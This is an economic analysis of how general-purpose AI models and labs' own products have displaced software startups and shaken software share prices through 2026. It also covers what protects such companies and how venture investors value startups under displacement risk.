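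Chegg lost most of its market but survived by becoming a much smaller company. In December 2025, it disclosed that its share price had averaged less than $1 over 30 trading days, which broke the New York Stock Exchange's rules. But almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, Chegg had $43.6 million in cash and investments and had cut its quarterly loss from $17.5 million to $4.7 million.

### When a lab sells a rival product

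A lab's own product can take a startup's existing customers as well as new ones, because it comes with a sales team, support and a finished interface. Cancellations and falling use are therefore among the first signs that this is happening. The startup may also buy its models from the lab, and so depend on a competitor for its most important input.

The coding tool Cursor launched in March 2023, nearly two years before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Cursor relied heavily on Anthropic's models. In its early days, it accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue from selling access to them, according to an employee's estimate reported by 鲍 in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives privately assured Cursor's leaders that Claude Code was more of a research effort than a major commercial product.

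Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates that Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025, about ten months after Claude Code launched. On January 5, 2026, Cursor's CEO, Michael Truell, called an "emergency" meeting of the whole staff and told them that Cursor had to develop its own models. By February, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion and Cursor's was about $2 billion, and developers were posting that they had cancelled Cursor to switch to Claude Code.

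Cursor had another reason to worry about its supplier. Anthropic had earlier cut off access to its models for Windsurf, a competing coding startup, while Windsurf was discussing a sale to OpenAI. Losing a model this way can make a startup's product worse overnight.

Cursor based its coding models, called Composer, on the open-weight model Kimi. Training and running them took more computing power than Cursor had, and in April 2026 it made a deal that gave SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If SpaceX didn't buy Cursor, it would pay $10 billion to work with it, AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reported. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14, according to Cursor (2026).

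Cursor lost its lead and some customers, but its market was growing fast enough to make up for both, so it would be an exaggeration to call its product obsolete. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $2.7 billion by June, a third higher than in February. At the start of 2025, the whole company had been valued at less than $3 billion.

Despite its growth, Cursor lost nearly $900 million in its last fiscal year, according to Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch*. By 鲍's account, its revenue for the year that ended in January 2026 was about $770 million, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. A company with losses that large needs new funding long before all its customers leave.

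The sale also led OpenAI to cut Cursor off in late August because it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, according to press reports summarised by Simplify. Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. By then Cursor could withstand losing a supplier, which would have been far more dangerous a year earlier.

Relay, which launched in 2021, sold software that used AI agents to automate routine work, such as handling email, and hoped to become the new Zapier. In July 2026 it announced that it would close. Free users lost access in August and paying customers in September, and founder Jacob Bank went to Google to lead product work on the Chrome browser, as reported in Ghanaian Times' *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google’s Chrome team* (2026).

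InternetUA's *Кладовище штучного інтелекту - вже відкрилося* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, links Relay's closure to OpenAI, Google and other large companies building similar automation into their own tools. The reporter's explanation is plausible, but the companies added the automation gradually, so there is no clear date from which to measure how long Relay lasted. Some of Relay's staff also had good jobs to go to, which makes closing a company easier.

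### When customers or new competitors write the software

AI coding agents let some customers replace a product themselves. Renewals decline first, since customers usually consider building their own version when the next bill is due. Williams (2026), a software engineer, writes in *Why are all the indie-friendly products dying at the same time?* that an agent can now reproduce in minutes features that used to justify a price of $15 a month.

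A company that builds its own version of a product also has to maintain it. A company with 100 employees on a plan that charges $15 per person per month pays $18,000 a year. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, building a replacement saves money only if it takes less than about six weeks of the engineer's time annually. A single developer with simple needs has much more reason to switch than an insurer that must keep records for regulators. But the insurer can still mention the option of building its own version when it negotiates, which can lower prices even where few customers build anything.

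Williams names several products that announced closures in the autumn of 2026, including the note-taking app Mem and the coding service Val Town. She blames homemade software only partly. Many of the companies had raised money around 2021, when it was easy to get, and couldn't raise more. Large companies had bought some of the others, including Lemon Squeezy (bought by Stripe) and Deno (bought by Cloudflare). A product can therefore disappear after its owners have sold the company, perhaps at a good profit.

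Cheap development also brings in competitors. Thiyagarajan Maruthavanan, an investor in AI startups, wrote in Fortune in April 2025 that the latest startups in his programme were finding a market for their product with 60% less capital than the previous year's, so the same money could support 2.5 times as many startups. He also described a startup whose new AI feature won rave reviews in January but had users complaining by March that it lagged behind competitors. These examples come from his own portfolio, and he doesn't name the startup, but the timing is plausible because a small team might need about two months to copy a feature.

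When a market gets crowded, prices and marketing costs should change first, because customers compare more offers and each seller has to spend more to be noticed. Funding should then become harder to raise, because growth slows even if no product is clearly better. Ollie, a privacy-focused AI assistant for families, had raised $7.5 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures before it announced that it would shut down on November 6, 2026. Chief executive Bill Lennon said competition from other assistants had kept it from growing fast enough to raise more money (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*). Ollie may still have had satisfied users when it closed, but too few to convince an investor.

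A month later, on December 6, Anything announced its closure, about a year after investors valued it at $100 million, and gave users until March 4, 2027, to move their projects (Chen, 2026, *Anything Shuts Down AI App Builder After $100M Valuation*). The San Francisco startup's software let people build apps by describing them, in a market that included Replit and the labs' own coding agents. The crowded market is an obvious possible cause, but the dates alone can't confirm it, because a startup with a high valuation can also fail through overspending or a dispute among its founders.

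### How long the damage took

The table gives the main intervals, each measured from the date customers could first use the rival capability to the first sign of damage visible to outsiders.

| Company | Product launched | Rival capability | First visible damage | Interval | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Around 2010 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Slower growth in new customers, reported May 2023 | 5 months | Job-skills training, then a jobs platform |
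| Jasper | Early 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Layoffs, July 2023 | 7 to 8 months | Focus on large marketing departments |
| Cursor | March 2023 | Claude Code, February 2025 | Overtaken in annualised revenue, late 2025 | About 10 months | Its own models, then sale to SpaceX |
| Relay | 2021 | Automation in OpenAI's and Google's tools, added gradually | Closure announced, July 2026 | Unclear | Closed, with some staff moving to Google |
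| Duolingo | 2012 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | No fall in users or revenue by autumn 2026 | None after almost 4 years | Put teaching quality and user growth first |

These intervals measure different things. Chegg was publicly traded and had to answer investors' questions every quarter, while Jasper could keep a fall in sign-ups private until it laid people off. Jasper's customers may therefore have begun to leave as early as Chegg's did. Cursor was still growing when Claude Code passed it, so ten months is how long Cursor took to lose first place.

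Duolingo, a language-learning app, looked to many investors like the next Chegg. Chatbots can hold a conversation in French and correct the learner's grammar. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it had the model build a French-learning app during the presentation. Duolingo's shares had risen sharply that day on strong results, but they lost much of that gain after the demonstration.

A year later, Duolingo's daily users were up 29% to 64.9 million and quarterly revenue was up 13.7% to $309 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). User growth had sped up for two quarters in a row, but revenue per daily user fell by about 12%. Duolingo had chosen to put user growth first, which could explain the decline. Competition from free chatbots could also explain it, by making it harder to charge more, and the accounts would look much the same in either case. The prediction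 that AI would take Duolingo's users has so far been wrong, but it is too early to tell whether AI has limited what Duolingo can charge.

Students could ask ChatGPT to do the work of Chegg or Duolingo from the same day, so a model's release date alone is a poor predictor of how quickly a product becomes obsolete. Chegg's customers mostly wanted answers, which ChatGPT gave them, but Duolingo's customers also want a reason to practise every day. This difference alone would have made a single forecast for "education companies" badly wrong.

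### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

In the second half of 2026, the news covered Relay, Ollie, Anything and the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.ai. Those four closures and bankruptcies would be a 10% failure rate if 40 startups had faced similar threats, or 0.1% if 4,000 had, and the coverage doesn't give the total. It also favours companies with well-known investors, and few journalists write about a startup that quietly changed its product and carried on.

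A reliable estimate would also need a comparison group, because startups often fail for other reasons. If 200 of 1,000 startups exposed to a new model closed within two years, and so did 180 of 1,000 similar startups that were not exposed, the model would account for about 20 of the closures. Researchers would have to classify startups as exposed or unexposed before the release, so that knowing which ones failed could not influence the classification.

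The available closure records fall well short of this. Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, counted 467 closures in 2022 and 543 in 2023 before that year ended, and thought both counts were probably too low (Carta, 2023). Carta's *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* (2024) attributes much of the rise to funding. Investment soared in 2021 and early 2022 and then dropped. Startups typically raise money every two to three years, so many that had raised at the peak needed more when it was hard to get. ChatGPT was released during this period, so simply comparing closures before and after its release would attribute to it closures that were coming anyway.

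Funding remained scarce for most startups. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that startups completed 4,859 new rounds on its platform in 2025, the fewest in at least six years and 41% below the 2021 peak. In the first quarter of 2026, Carta found, AI companies received more than 60% of the money. A startup can therefore run out of cash because investors expect AI to replace its product, even if its customers are happy and no model can yet do what the product does.

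In *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026), SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, reports that AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier. Companies that sell business software by subscription made up 27.3%, and most of them had started before 2023. SimpleClosure concludes that AI is hurting older software companies much more than new AI ones.

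That may be right, but the figures support it only weakly. SimpleClosure contrasts the 14.4% with AI's 86% share of the money invested in US startups. The share of money invested is a poor guide to the share of companies, especially when Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in one round. The AI companies are also younger. A startup founded in 2024 can't yet have failed at the age of four, and startups with plenty of cash left are less likely to have closed. SimpleClosure expects the AI companies' results to become clear over the next two to three years. Its clients may not be typical, since the data only include startups that paid for an orderly closure.

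The reasons founders gave for closing don't isolate the effect of new models. About 28% cited a lack of money, and almost as many cited a change of priorities, conflict or burnout. A founder whose customers had moved to ChatGPT could honestly give any of these reasons. The timing of closures is more informative. The typical company closed 2.28 years after it last raised money, the same as in the first half of 2025. That gap should eventually shrink if new models are putting funded startups out of business much faster than before, but it hasn't yet.

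The gap also explains why closures are a late sign of obsolescence. A startup that raised money in early 2024 and lost its market that summer might survive until the middle of 2026. The mix of companies closing also changes slowly. Companies that had raised a Series A, usually the first large round after the seed stage, rose from about 6% of closures in 2024 to about 14% in 2025, according to SimpleClosure's *state of startup shutdowns 2025* (2025). Their share fell to 11.2% in the first half of 2026. Those companies had raised money years earlier, and no single model release can explain when they closed.

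Startups that change products are even harder to count, because they don't have to tell any registry when they drop their main feature and sell something else to the same customers. Evidence linking closures, product changes or lost funding to particular model releases is therefore thin, and any precise figure for how many startups a new model puts out of business is a guess.

### More new firms after ChatGPT

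The evidence on new firms is much better. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the registration records of 12.8 million companies that opened in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres each. In 10,183 of these, someone had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which the researchers took as a sign that people there knew how to use AI.

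They then compared the change in new registrations after ChatGPT's release in these "high-AI" hexagons with the change in other hexagons of the same city:

effect = (high-AI after − high-AI before) − (others after − others before)

The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced a whole city equally in a given quarter, such as a local tax cut. Each high-AI hexagon gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. Across all 10,183 high-AI hexagons, that comes to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in the country. This total assumes that ChatGPT had no effect in the other hexagons. The true national effect would be larger if ChatGPT also helped founders there, and smaller if some founders registered in a technology district instead of a neighbouring district.

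All of the increase came from small firms, those with less than one million yuan (about $140,000) in registered capital. Nationally, their share of new companies rose from 33.8% before ChatGPT to 51.4% after its release, while the number of larger new firms fell. In the high-AI areas, a smaller share of founders had started another company in the previous three years, so first-time entrepreneurs seem to have benefited most. New firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. The increase was largest in fields where AI is easy to apply, such as retail, business services and online platforms.

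ChatGPT wasn't officially available in mainland China, although people reached it through foreign accounts, and Baidu and Alibaba soon released substitutes. A bigger problem is that China ended its strict Covid controls in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, and technology districts might have recovered faster than the rest of their cities. Cai and colleagues have good but partial evidence against this explanation. When they repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely vanished. It should have persisted if innovative districts in general were just recovering faster.

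In July 2024, China also began requiring shareholders by law to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gave founders a reason to declare less. This could have made some new firms look smaller on paper. But the shift towards small firms began soon after ChatGPT's release, well before the law took effect, so the law can't explain most of the shift.

The result supports the idea that AI makes it cheaper to start a company. It is weaker evidence about competition in software, because many of the extra firms were probably shops and service businesses that use AI rather than sell it. The claims startup can't use a 6% rise in Chinese company registrations to estimate how many direct competitors it will face.

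The study also covers only how many firms open, not how long they last. If 6% more companies start every year and the failure rate stays the same, closures will eventually rise by 6% too, without products becoming obsolete any faster.

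## What protects a software company from general-purpose models?

A software company can lose its technical lead and still keep its customers if it holds something else they need, such as their records or approval to work in their industry. Investors spent much of 2026 trying to work out which companies have this protection. US software shares lost more than a quarter of their value between late January and April, but by October they had reached their highest level of the year.

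### Teece's theory of complementary assets

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that copy it. He argued that the outcome depends largely on how easy the invention is to copy and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning the things besides the technology that a company needs to earn money from it. One of his examples is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. Hospitals also needed training and servicing, which General Electric was better able to provide, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

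Complementary assets protect their owner only if rivals can't easily get them. Any startup can rent servers, so having servers is no advantage. A collection of old insurance claims, with a record of how each was settled, is much harder to obtain.

AI software is usually easy to copy because competitors can rent the same models and have coding agents write similar code. By Teece's reasoning, the claims startup's profits will depend more on its data on past claims and its links to insurers' record systems than on its software. If another supplier controls those systems, it can take most of the profit by charging the startup for access or adding its own claims feature.

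### Six protections and their limits

Private data helps protect a software company when its product works better with information that competitors can't get. Thomson Reuters owns the Westlaw legal database, and a model that writes good legal prose still has to find the right cases. But a rival may be able to copy some of what a product has learned by asking it many questions and training on the answers, a technique called distillation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) recounts Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese labs did this to Claude, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges.

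Distillation works less well for long tasks. If the copy has a probability *ε* of straying from the original's path at each step, its probability of straying at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ. With a 1% chance per step, that comes to 63% over 100 steps. Once the copy strays, it has had little training in how to recover. Taboga still considers it an open question how long private data will protect its owner.

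Records that customers depend on are a different kind of protection, because the customer usually owns them. The fund manager Janus Henderson calls the software that holds them "systems of record", in contrast to "systems of engagement", where the interface is most of the product. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) quotes a comparison of replacing a system of record to open-heart surgery. Agents make replacement cheaper because they can copy years of records and run the old and new systems side by side to look for differences. The payments company Klarna has already replaced Salesforce and Workday with its own software. But Klarna has many engineers, and most companies have more to lose from a botched move than they would save on subscriptions.

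Integration with daily work protects a product because staff know its screens and have built their routines around it. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, argues that this protection collapses once people can type what they want. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer relationships, now lets people use its data from inside ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. A Salesforce executive said customers' existing permissions and workflows carry over (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). The records and rules stay in Salesforce, but a salesperson who spends the day in ChatGPT has less reason to care which company's software holds them.

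An agent can write a replacement program overnight, but it can't accept legal liability for it. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need suppliers that can document how they handle data, pass audits and pay for mistakes. Regulatory approval and contractual trust therefore protect a software company from agents better than a familiar interface does. However, a large lab or cloud company can go through the same approval process and probably has more money to pay claims than a startup does.

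Distribution lets a company sell something new to customers it already has. In 2026 Salesforce bought the customer-service startup Fin for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. In Teece's terms, the owner of the sales force was buying the technology. Distribution is weaker protection against the labs, which now have very large customer bases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) describes the danger for legal software companies that sell little more than a wrapper around a lab's model, since their customers could go directly to the lab.

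### Lock-in from experience

The sixth protection is knowledge gained from use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this knowledge ties an application company to one lab. In the first of two periods, the lab sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish. The application company then adapts the lab's model for its users, and the more they use it, the cheaper it becomes to adapt that lab's models again. In the second period, a rival lab arrives, and the application company chooses between the two labs.

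Publishing more information helps the application company now but makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. The lab's best strategy depends on how much the application company learns from use. If the company learns little, the lab should publish everything, charge a high fee and let the company leave. If it learns more, keeping it as a customer becomes worthwhile, so the lab should keep the fee high but publish less. If it learns a great deal, the lab should cut its early fee to encourage use. The lab can then publish more, because experience will keep the company from leaving.

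This is a theory of what profit-seeking companies would do, with no data on what they have done. It also describes how the lab is protected, at the application company's expense. But the same reasoning applies to the claims startup and an insurer. Suppose it costs an insurer $100,000 to fit a new claims product to its procedures, but only $30,000 a year to update one it already knows well. The startup can then charge up to $70,000 more than an equally good rival in the year of a possible switch. If 80% of that saving carries over to the rival's product, fitting the rival's product costs only $44,000, and the startup's advantage shrinks to $14,000.

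Agents will probably let customers carry over more when they change products, because agents can read the old instructions and rewrite them for the new product. Xu and colleagues find that such portability makes customers harder to retain. Some application companies already switch models completely. Taboga reports that Lindy, a startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, the share of traffic going to the four leading US labs' closed models fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Even with less loyal customers, these models' volume grew nearly 40-fold because the market was growing so fast.

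### Who lost value when DeepSeek and Kimi arrived

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, examined which companies investors considered protected by comparing two Chinese model releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models were close to the best available, and US share indexes fell by almost the same amount each time, but the losses hit different companies.

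| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, so Nvidia lost the most. Kimi K3 had no comparable cost advantage. A standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced text at less than half the speed. Investors saw another credible company selling AI at about the existing price.

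Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that sell models much like Kimi and little else, fell the most in July. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 came out. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have cloud services, apps and existing customers to help sell them, and their shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that complementary assets like these matter more than a company's nationality or whether it publishes its models.

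That conclusion is plausible, but the share prices also fit a simpler explanation. AI models are a small part of Alibaba's and Tencent's business, so even losing all of that part would have moved their shares less. The table also has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu and MiniMax, so it can't show whether they would have held up better after R1. Both periods overlapped with company earnings reports, and the July period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects and calls the evidence descriptive.

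Events after the July release fit the theory better than the prices do. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

### The fall and recovery of software shares

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026. On January 30 it added plug-ins that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. On Tuesday, February 3, Thomson Reuters shares fell nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% that day and slipped again on Wednesday, bringing its losses over six straight sessions to about $830 billion, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader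 Market* (2026) reports a 6% fall on Tuesday for a different group of shares, chosen by Goldman Sachs.

The plug-ins can't have caused most of the losses in software shares up to that point. They came out on the last trading day of January, and a large exchange-traded fund of software shares lost 15% that month, its worst since 2008, according to The Edge Singapore. Struta (2026) reports that an index of North American software shares was down more than 20% for the year by February 6, while the S&P 500 was flat. Investors were already worried about AI and software before the plug-ins gave them a specific product to worry about.

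On February 24, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to software from companies such as Salesforce, DocuSign and LegalZoom. Law Gazette reported that Thomson Reuters' chief executive took part in the event, where Anthropic showed how his company had rebuilt its legal assistant with Claude's tools. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that the shares recovered somewhat as Anthropic formed these partnerships. The plug-ins had wiped out nearly a fifth of Thomson Reuters' value three weeks before the announcement, but the company's legal database gave Anthropic a reason to work with it.

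Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, ran a small event study around the same date. It concerns a different fear, that Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and insurers still use. The sample has 31 companies. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from old computer systems, and 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies that serve as the benchmark.

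From the day before the event to the day after, the eight service companies trailed the benchmark by 6.4 percentage points, and the financial companies trailed it by 2.6 points. Almost all of this happened on February 23, the day before the event. Without that day, the service companies were only 0.9 points behind and the financial companies were slightly ahead. The main news had therefore reached investors before the date the study treats as the event.

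The result suggests that investors feared most for companies whose work an agent might do. But eight companies in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent cases. How often a company's filings mentioned old systems didn't reliably predict its loss. Because Salesforce, ServiceNow and Adobe are in the benchmark, the study can't measure how far software shares fell. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

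Software shares hit a low in April, more than 26% below their late-January level, but were recovering strongly by August 26. That day, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, 2026) called the panic misguided. It argues that agents need customer histories to do useful work and that Salesforce already holds them for most large companies, so cheaper AI should make its data more valuable. This is a good argument that the records will remain useful, but a weaker one that Salesforce will capture their value. Those companies own the histories, and may let another vendor's agent use them and expect Salesforce to charge little for access.

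Company results had also improved the mood. Only one of the thirteen S&P 500 software companies that had reported by then had missed its revenue forecast, according to 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026). On October 6 the software index reached its highest level since November 2025, according to Jose's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026). Shares in some cybersecurity companies had more than doubled during the year because businesses were spending heavily to defend themselves in the age of AI.

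Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% in March to 20.6%, which raises the expected level of earnings by only about 6%. A research note summarised in 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) found that the median share among 49 software companies rose 45% between late June and early October, while expected earnings per share rose only 8%. Most of the recovery therefore came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit. They had become less afraid without learning that the companies were safe. One investment strategist told Jose that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

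AI shares sold off again in early November. On December 2, Salesforce gave a disappointing forecast and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Two days later, they were down nearly 28% for the year (Jadeja, 2026, *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*).

### Did investors contradict themselves?

During the February fall, Bank of America's Vivek Arya accused investors of holding two incompatible beliefs. They were selling shares in the big cloud companies because spending on AI might earn too little, and selling software shares because AI would be used so widely that it would make existing software obsolete. Dubach agrees that the two beliefs can't both be true.

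But a share price averages over several possible futures. Suppose AI is equally likely to disappoint or to replace a lot of software. If it disappoints, cloud companies lose 40% of their value and software companies are unharmed. If it replaces a lot of software, cloud companies gain 10% and software companies lose half their value. Cloud companies' shares should then fall 15% today and software companies' shares 25%, although neither future is bad for both.

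Software companies and the cloud companies that run AI could also both lose at the same time. If many companies can supply equally good models, competition will push down the price of AI, and most of the benefit will go to customers. An insurer could then replace an expensive software subscription with a cheap agent, while the cloud company that runs the agent earns a poor return on its data centres. This is realistic because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. Arya's charge applies to someone who is certain that AI will be both useless and everywhere, but share prices can fall without anyone believing that.

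### Revenue, renewals and paid users

Salesforce's revenue gives little evidence of a collapse. It was $11.63 billion in the three months to October 2026, up 13% on a year earlier. Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce had bought between the two periods, contributed $470 million of that, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Revenue a year earlier was $10.3 billion (Salesforce, 2025), so growth without Informatica was about 8%, compared with 9% the year before.

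Salesforce's forecast of 8 to 10% growth in the next quarter upset investors. Part of the apparent slowdown is due to the timing of the Informatica purchase, which Salesforce completed in November 2025. Most of the purchase's boost to year-over-year growth will now disappear. Analysts knew this and had still expected more growth. They also expected revenue already under contract to grow 11%, but Salesforce forecast 9%.

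Long contracts make revenue a late sign of trouble, and Wheatley reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts the company had extended contracts of all types. Renewal rates would be more informative. Dubach puts them at 95% or more for companies with recurring revenue, but a customer that renews with 60 users instead of 100 still counts as a renewal. The number of paid users would reveal the drop, but Salesforce investors have mainly Benioff's description of its paid users as "durable". Price rises can hide such losses in the revenue figures. A company that raises prices by 9% and sells 1% fewer subscriptions still reports growth of about 8%.

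Paid users matter because so much business software is priced per user. If agents let a customer do the same work with fewer staff, it needs fewer subscriptions even if it is happy with the product. The research firm IDC expects pure per-user pricing to be obsolete by 2028. Goldman Sachs is more optimistic and expects the application software market to grow 13% a year to $780 billion in 2030, with agents making up over 60% of it. That leaves less than $312 billion for conventional software. At that growth rate, the total market would have been about $420 billion in 2025, so unless agents were already a large part of it, even this forecast implies that conventional software sales will shrink by about a quarter.

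Software companies hope to replace the lost subscriptions by selling agents themselves. Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, had annualised revenue of more than $1.5 billion by July, according to Salesforce (2026). That is only about 3% of the company's expected revenue for the year, and Salesforce had just started counting other AI products in the figure. In December it stopped publishing the figure (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). It reported instead that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, which shows that customers use the agents but not how much they pay for them.

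The claims startup would face the same problem if it charged per user. Suppose an insurer has 100 reviewers who handle 100,000 claims a year, and pays $1,200 a year for each reviewer's subscription. If the startup's agent lets 60 reviewers do the work, the insurer renews but pays $72,000 instead of $120,000. The startup could recover the $48,000 by charging 48 cents per claim. But model fees of 20 cents a claim would leave it only $28,000 of that, and a rival renting the same model could charge 30 cents. The startup can hold its price only if switching would cost the insurer more than the $18,000 a year it would save.

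## How do venture investors choose companies when AI may soon change the market?

The investors who sold software shares in February could do so within minutes. A venture capital investor, who buys part of a young private company, usually has to wait years for an exit. An exit is either a sale of the whole company or an initial public offering (IPO), in which the company first sells shares to the public. A forecast of AGI within three years is therefore a much bigger problem for a venture fund than for a stock trader.

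A typical venture fund lasts about ten years. Pension funds, universities and other backers promise it money at the start, and its managers choose most of their companies in the first three to five years. They keep some cash for later rounds in the best ones and then wait for exits. Most investments return little or nothing, so the fund depends on a few very large gains.

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups and wants to triple its $100 million before fees. Twelve startups fail, six return what the fund paid, and one returns five times as much. Together these 19 bring in $55 million. The last startup has to bring in the other $245 million, or 49 times what the fund paid. If the fund still owns 10% of it at the exit, the startup must be worth about $2.5 billion.

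A fund that starts in December 2026 would normally expect an exit in the early or middle 2030s. Demis Hassabis forecast in October that AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2029, when the fund may still be making first investments. Holding 20 companies also gives less protection than usual, because their risks from AI may be linked. If each company had an independent 50% chance of losing its market to AI, the chance of all 20 losing theirs would be about one in a million, but it would be 50% if a single new model would eliminate either all 20 markets or none.

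### What displacement risk does to a startup's value

Suppose the claims startup has a 10% chance of an exit at $1 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. The average outcome is $100 million. An investor who wants 10% a year for waiting would pay less than that today, and less still if there is an annual chance *d* that a general model or a rival's product takes the startup's market first. For an exit in *T* years, the whole company is worth

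$100 million × (1 − *d*)ᵀ ÷ 1.1ᵀ

| Annual displacement risk | Exit in 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75.1 million | $62.1 million | $51.3 million | $38.6 million |
| 10% | $54.8 million | $36.7 million | $24.5 million | $13.4 million |
| 20% | $38.5 million | $20.3 million | $10.8 million | $4.1 million |
| 30% | $25.8 million | $10.4 million | $4.2 million | $1.1 million |

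A 20% annual risk cuts the value of a three-year exit roughly in half and that of a ten-year exit by almost 90%. This is equivalent to demanding a return of 37.5% a year instead of 10%. With that risk and an exit seven years away, the claims startup is worth $10.8 million. Halving the risk, perhaps with long contracts and links to insurers' records, would raise that to $24.5 million. If the risk stayed at 20%, reaching the exit two years sooner would raise the value to $20.3 million.

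A safe company may still fail to attract investors if the return takes too long. A company with a 10% risk and a ten-year wait is worth about half as much as one with a 30% risk and a three-year wait.

The formula assumes the same risk of displacement every year. An investor who instead fears a single event, such as a 50% chance that AGI destroys the startup's market in year three, should halve the value of every later exit and apply no further discount for displacement. The formula also ignores the possibility that AI makes the winners bigger. If better models let the startup settle whole claims, its exit might be worth $3 billion, which would triple every figure in the table. Even then, a 20% annual risk over ten years would reduce the exit's value to less than a third of what a $1 billion exit would be worth with no risk.

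Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and predicted enormous demand for chips and electricity. He then founded an investment firm with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm was buying shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, had a stake in Anthropic, and planned smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. These investments follow closely from his forecast. But unlike a venture fund, his hedge fund can sell most of those shares quickly if he turns out to be wrong.

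### Where the money went in 2026

AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that investors put into US startups in the first three quarters of 2026, according to data from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association reported in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Worldwide, AI's share of funding in the third quarter was almost two-thirds, according to Crunchbase data reported in *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026). The US figure is higher partly because it includes the first half of the year, when the biggest labs raised most of their money.

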